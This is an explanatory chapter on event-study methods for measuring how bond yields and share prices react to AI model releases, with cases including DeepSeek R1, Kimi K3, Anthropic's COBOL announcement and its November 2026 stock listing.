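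### How to make an event study

The researcher first chooses the dates on which investors learned something new, and then estimates how the share normally moves with the market. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, uses roughly the period from 120 to 20 trading days before the news, so that the news itself doesn't distort the estimate. The difference on each day is

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return),

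where *α* is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move and *β* is its beta. Adding up the abnormal returns over the days around the news, called the event window, gives the cumulative abnormal return.

Suppose A's shares have an *α* of zero and a beta of 1.5. On the day of a release the market rises by 1% and A's shares by 4%, so the abnormal return is 2.5%. The next day the market falls by 0.4% and A's shares rise by 0.2%, which adds another 0.8%. The cumulative abnormal return is 3.3%.

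The researcher then has to test whether 3.3% is unusual. If A's daily abnormal returns normally have a standard deviation of 2%, the two-day standard deviation is about 2.8%, and a move of 3.3% or more in either direction would happen by chance about one time in four. One release is therefore very weak evidence, but if the average over 25 separate releases were also 3.3%, chance would be very unlikely to explain it, because the standard deviation of that average is less than 0.6%.

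A short window may miss trades by investors who react late or who heard the news early, while a long one includes more unrelated news. Neither captures the value that investors had already priced in. If a new model is worth $100 billion to A and investors gave its release an 80% chance beforehand, the announcement raises A's market value by only $20 billion.

### Bond yields around 30 model releases

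Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. They studied US government bonds because the payments on these bonds don't depend directly on AI. A developer's share price can change because investors expect different profits or because they value future money differently, while a bond price mostly reflects how investors value future money.

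Average yields fell by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Outside experts had early access to some of the models, so the news may have leaked, but yields would also fall early if something other than AI were pushing them down.

A change of ten basis points in the discount rate can matter to the valuation of a developer whose profits are far in the future. In the earlier reverse valuation of Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, lowering the rate from 15% to 14.9% alone adds about $22 billion to the company's value.

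To test the result, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real releases, and checked how often the random dates produced as large a change. For a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, the share was about 4% after a correction for testing many bonds at once. For 30 days on each side, it was 13%. A second test, which shifted the yields backwards and forwards in time relative to the release dates, gave 8% for the shorter window and 15% for the longer one. The evidence is therefore fairly good for the shorter window and weak for the longer one. The longer windows also overlap so much that an average day falls into about two of them, which makes it hard to attribute a change in yields to any one release.

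Andrews and Farboodi then used forecasts from the site Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases and showed no significant change around the 13. Random dates matched the decline around the 17 less than 1% of the time in the shorter window and 4% of the time in the longer one.

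This is the best evidence that bond investors were reacting to AI. It fits news that a jump has become more likely much better than news about which company will win, since lenders to the US government have little reason to care whether OpenAI or Google comes first. Oddly, though, yields didn't rise when forecasters became more pessimistic. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those 13 releases were mildly good news. Around them, forecasters on average became slightly more confident that human-level AI would arrive before 2040, though their confidence rose less than it did around the other 17.

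With so few dates, a coincidence can greatly distort the results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out on the same day in March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping any one date left the results similar. Dropping two or three never reversed the decline around good news, but some combinations made it statistically insignificant.

The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no lasting pattern around the same releases. If these releases had made a jump in capability noticeably more likely, Nvidia's shares should have risen, because Nvidia can sell chips to whichever AI developer wins. Investors may have already expected most of the news, or the volatility of Nvidia's shares may have hidden a modest effect.

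### Why yields might fall on good AI news

As the previous section explained, faster growth or a higher risk of extinction should normally raise interest rates. Falling yields could therefore mean that investors expect consumption to grow more slowly or think an extreme outcome has become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model to calculate that, to explain the fall in yields, an average release would have to lower expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that comes to almost 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. These totals are hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the model's assumptions are restrictive.

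Extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation for the changes in bond prices. Extinction would make an ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked bond equally worthless, so a change in that risk shouldn't affect their relative price. Yet the relative price did change for bonds with nine or more years to run.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer a rival explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors Are Long in AI* (2026). They argue that good AI news raises expected economic growth, which improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer. Investors therefore accept a lower yield on that debt, even though they value safe future money exactly as before.

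If Kung and colleagues' explanation were right, insurance against a default by the US government should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of five-year insurance mostly followed its normal path, although five-year yields had fallen. If only government debt had become safer, the extra yield that companies pay compared with the government should also have widened around good AI news, but they found that it didn't. That is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the same news may have made companies' debt safer too.

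Another possibility, from the economist Ricardo Caballero, is that AI enriches households that are already wealthy. They save more of their money than others do, and their extra savings push interest rates down.

An appraiser who sees yields fall after a release needs to know which explanation is right, because they have different effects on A's value:

| Why yields fall | Discount rate for A's shares | Economic growth in A's forecast |
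|---|---|---|
| Investors expect slower consumption growth | Lower | Lower |
| Wealthy households save more | Lower | Same or higher |
| Government debt becomes safer | About the same | Higher |
| Wealth moves from bondholders to shareholders, as in Maresca's model | Possibly higher, because the equity premium rises | Higher |

Copying a fall in bond yields into A's discount rate without changing the forecast is right only in some versions of the second row.

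### The opposite result for open-weight models

Nearly all the developers in Andrews and Farboodi's study keep their best models closed. Björkegren added developers such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral and studied 47 releases, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. In windows of 15 trading days on each side of a release, long-term yields fell by roughly ten basis points around the typical closed release and rose by roughly ten around the typical open-weight one. Across all 47 releases, the change was close to zero.

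Björkegren points out that the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's estimates implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 had pushed long-term yields 1.5 percentage points below where they would otherwise have been, when those yields averaged about 4.25%. Including open-weight releases removes most of that gap, which makes the overall effect easier to believe.

Open-weight and closed models use similar technology, so investors may be reacting to who will receive the gains. The developer of a closed model keeps more of them, while many companies can run an open-weight model and may borrow to buy the computers they need, which would raise interest rates. If so, Björkegren's result partly reflects how gains will be split between developers and everybody else, but it can't help an appraiser decide between A and B.

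The two studies partly conflict. Andrews and Farboodi got similar results when they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight. Their strongest result depends on a difference between releases that moved AI forecasts earlier and those that moved them later, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference between the two groups. In some of his tests, the rise around open-weight releases was also hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. It would be premature to assume any fixed change in interest rates when forecasting the effects of A's next release.

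### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Changes in share prices can show which companies investors expect to gain or lose. Taboga compared two Chinese releases that lowered American share indexes by almost the same amount but hurt very different companies.

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported a very low training cost, which later analyses questioned. Stock prices barely reacted until 27 January, when they fell after people had tried the model and outside analyses had circulated. A standard two-day window after the release would have missed the fall.

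Investors reacted almost immediately when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 was nearly as capable as the best models, but it wasn't especially cheap. Running it through a standard set of tests cost 29% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but several times as much as some slightly weaker models.

| Share or index | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
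| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |

The last two rows come from futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges before either company had listed its shares. Few people traded them, so their prices are less reliable than those in the other rows.

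Taboga interprets the DeepSeek reaction as a response to news about the cost of making AI. If developers could train and run an excellent model with far fewer chips, Nvidia would sell less than investors had assumed. The probability tree doesn't cover this case. It predicts only that Nvidia gains when a jump becomes more likely and is little affected when the likely winner changes. An appraiser who treats every impressive model as good news for chip makers would have predicted the wrong direction for Nvidia's stock. Demand for AI chips didn't decline in the following 18 months, though, so investors may have overreacted.

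The price moves after Kimi K3's release fit news about which developers will win. Until then, Zhipu AI had offered the highest-scoring open-weight model, and MiniMax had a similar niche in models that accept images and video. Both small companies mainly sold AI models and suddenly had a stronger rival. Alibaba and Tencent also build open-weight models but lost only about 1%, perhaps because they have large businesses in other areas. Anthropic's futures fell less than the Nasdaq 100, so there is no sign that investors saw Kimi K3 as a particular threat to Anthropic.

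Taboga doesn't subtract normal returns or claim that the releases caused the declines. Both windows were during earnings season. In July 2026, investors were also lowering their valuations of chip makers generally, and the US-Iran war was escalating again. These events could have added to the effect of Kimi K3 or hidden part of it. The differences between companies are better evidence than the falls in the indexes, because a war is unlikely to affect Zhipu AI in particular.

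### Companies that gain when people use more AI

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured how strongly each company's share price moves with growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They then compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

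From the release until five trading days later, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for other things that affect returns, such as company size and recent price trends, reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was significant only at the 10% level. The response to 36 releases by other developers was weaker.

Some of the 1.7% would have happened anyway. The most exposed companies also did better in weeks without a major release, by about 0.34% a week, a fifth as much. As in the bond studies, prices began moving before the release. From five days before it to ten days after, the gap between the two groups reached about 3.5%.

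This result concerns which companies benefit as AI spreads, rather than how AI developers' shares respond. AppLovin, which helps makers of mobile apps advertise, had the highest exposure in the S&P 500. The travel company Expedia and the storage manufacturer Western Digital also ranked high, while technology companies as a group had almost no exposure on average. The result is therefore closer to a reaction to news that a jump has become more likely than to news about which developer will win, although investors could react in the same way to ordinary progress.

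One reason Andrews and Farboodi found no pattern in the S&P 500 may be that a release raises some companies' shares and lowers others', which can leave the index unchanged. But the two studies cover different dates, and neither tests this explanation directly.

The main weakness of Borri and colleagues' study is its short and unusual sample. The study covers 108 weeks of share prices from a period when AI was spreading very fast, and OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, much of it by software developers.

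### Anthropic's product news in early 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic promoted its coding tool as a way to modernise software written in COBOL, a programming language that many banks still rely on. Reuters reported that shares in IBM, which earns money from such systems, then had their worst day since 2000.

Gong studied 31 companies around this news. Eight of them, including IBM and Accenture, sell maintenance or modernisation of old systems. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems. The other seven are software and infrastructure companies, such as Microsoft and Salesforce, whose average return served as the benchmark. These were the average cumulative abnormal returns around 24 February:

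| Event window | Companies that service old systems | Financial companies that use them |
|---|---|---|
| From the day itself to one day after | −0.9% | +0.3% |
| One day before to one day after | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| Three days before to three days after | −7.6% | −4.8% |

Almost all of the 6.4% fall therefore happened on 23 February, the day before the official event date. CNBC covered the story that day, and Gong treats its coverage as part of the same event. A researcher who used only the first row would have seen almost no fall.

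The service companies' losses make sense if AI can do the work they charge for. It makes little difference to IBM whether that AI comes from Anthropic or OpenAI, so this was news about what AI can do, not about which developer will win. Banks' shares fell too, which is more puzzling because cheaper modernisation should save them money. They fell another 3.1% around 5 March, when Anthropic published a report on AI and jobs, while the service companies' shares hardly moved. Gong suggests that investors had begun to worry about the cost of reorganising work around AI, but a few days of price changes can't confirm that.

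The study can't show whether software companies lost value, because Gong used them as the benchmark, which sets their average abnormal return to zero. If software companies also fell, the true loss for service companies was larger than 6.4%. The sample is also tiny, and eight companies in the same business falling on the same day provide much less evidence than eight separate events would. Gong presents the results as exploratory.

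An appraiser valuing A would be wrong to add the service companies' lost value to A's. The service companies' customers may keep most of the savings, and part of the loss may reflect work that other developers' models will do.

### Anthropic's first days on the stock market

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 let observers see directly how investors reacted to a leading developer's news. Anthropic sold shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. By 24 November the shares were below $83.

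| Day | Closing price | Change | Nasdaq 100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 19 November | $97.17 | +17.1% from the offering price | – | – |
| Friday 20 November | $88.30 | −9.1% | −4.6% | −4.5 points |
| Monday 23 November | about $87.70 | −0.7% | +6.1% | −6.8 points |
| Tuesday 24 November | $81.91 | −6.6% | about −1.6% | −5.0 points |

The index figure for Tuesday comes from early trading, so the last difference is approximate.

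Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on Thursday and reached $115.10, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that they were back near $97 within about half an hour. By the end of the day, investors who bought at the opening price had lost 13%, while those who bought in the offering were up 17%.

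On Friday Anthropic's stock fell as low as $83.05 before recovering to close down 9%. It was already down almost 10% before the market opened (Phillips, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Came Within 5 Cents of Its $83 IPO Price*), so hardly any of the day's loss came during normal trading hours.

AI shares soared on Monday, but Anthropic's didn't. Before trading began on Tuesday, Anthropic's shares were priced at $82.59, down 5.8% from an implied Monday close of about $87.70 (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels*, 2026). They fell to $75.61 during the day before closing at $81.91 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026).

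*Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (Tangermann, 2026) contrasts the fall in Anthropic's share price with the mathematical breakthrough a few days earlier. Investors may not care about capability, but there are several other possible explanations for the fall.

**Other bad news.** Nvidia and Broadcom each fell 12% on Friday, Nvidia after Reuters reported that regulators were investigating its accounting, and Broadcom after a report that Google had cut its plans for Broadcom's AI chips. This news could explain all of Anthropic's fall that day. If Anthropic's beta was 2, a 4.6% drop in the Nasdaq 100 would normally lower its shares by about 9.3%, almost exactly their actual fall. If its beta was 1, about half of the fall remains unexplained. Nobody could estimate the beta in the usual way, because Anthropic had traded for only one day.

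Bad market news can't easily explain all three days, because the Nasdaq 100 recovered on Monday. From Thursday's close to Tuesday, the index hardly changed while Anthropic lost almost 16%. But the index may be a poor benchmark for Monday. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026) reports that Nvidia rose 31% that day because its board had reinstated the chief executive who had left on 12 November. There is no reason why his return should have helped Anthropic as much as Nvidia.

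**The first-day price may have been too high.** Newly listed shares often move a lot while buyers and sellers look for a price. Phillips notes that Facebook's and Uber's shares both fell 11% on their second day, and Arm's fell 4%. An investment manager quoted by Tangermann thought Anthropic, like most new companies, had probably listed at too high a price. But three brokers remained positive about the shares, Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*.

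**Investors may have expected the result.** Those who value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion presumably believe that its models will do remarkable things. If they had given a result like this an 80% chance, the proof could add only a fifth of its worth to the valuation. This would explain a lack of reaction, but not a fall in the valuation.

The proof earns little money because few customers pay for proofs, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that use its models for other work. The proof would raise the value of the shares mainly by making investors more confident about future products.

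**Rivals may be close behind.** If investors thought OpenAI or Google could soon do the same, they would have seen the proof mostly as evidence that a jump in AI capability was more likely. That should have raised Anthropic's value along with everyone else's, but by less than a breakthrough that only Anthropic could make. Cheaper competition was also in the news. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, mentions an Nvidia-backed rival as a possible reason for Tuesday's fall, and Tangermann points to the Nvidia chief executive's support for open-weight models. Nvidia's good news on Monday may therefore have been slightly bad for Anthropic.

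### Why one case can't separate these explanations

These explanations can all be true, and there is only one series of prices to test them on. Anthropic's value should rise if a capability jump becomes more likely or if Anthropic becomes more likely to win it, so neither kind of news explains the fall by itself. The proof may have had no effect, or a positive effect that something else outweighed. On Tuesday, when the shares first fell below their offering price, Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) described the cause as not immediately clear.

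The proof could have had a large effect on Anthropic's value without anyone being able to detect it in the share price. If Anthropic's daily returns normally have a standard deviation of 6%, which is plausible at present, its value would change by less than 12% in either direction on about 95% of ordinary days. A 12% change is about $210 billion at Thursday's closing value of $1.75 trillion. In the earlier probability tree, raising a developer's chance of winning by five percentage points adds about $150 billion to its value, which is within that range.

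The timing also makes the market's reaction to the proof hard to measure. The proof came out on Friday, and the community that maintains Lean, the language in which a computer checked it, certified it on Saturday, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Investors who wanted confirmation couldn't trade on it until Monday, when Nvidia's news dominated the market. Their reaction is therefore missing from Friday's prices and mixed with the reaction to Nvidia's news in Monday's.

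The result also depends on which day the window ends. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 10.98% on 27 November, while the Nasdaq Composite rose 2.31%. That day's gain reversed more than half of the shares' loss relative to the market between 20 and 24 November. A writer who stopped at 24 November could conclude that investors had ignored a breakthrough, while one who started at 27 November could conclude the opposite.

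### What a second listed developer would add

Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027. Researchers could then compare how two leading developers' share prices react to the same news.

Suppose that after one of A's releases, A's abnormal return is 6% and B's is −2%. The 8-point gap suggests that the news was mostly about which company will win, whereas a rise in both shares would point to a higher chance of a capability jump. Bad news for the whole AI industry would lower both shares but leave the gap roughly unchanged, as long as the two companies have similar betas. A single gap is noisy, so researchers would need to average it over perhaps 20 or 30 releases before an appraiser could rely on it.
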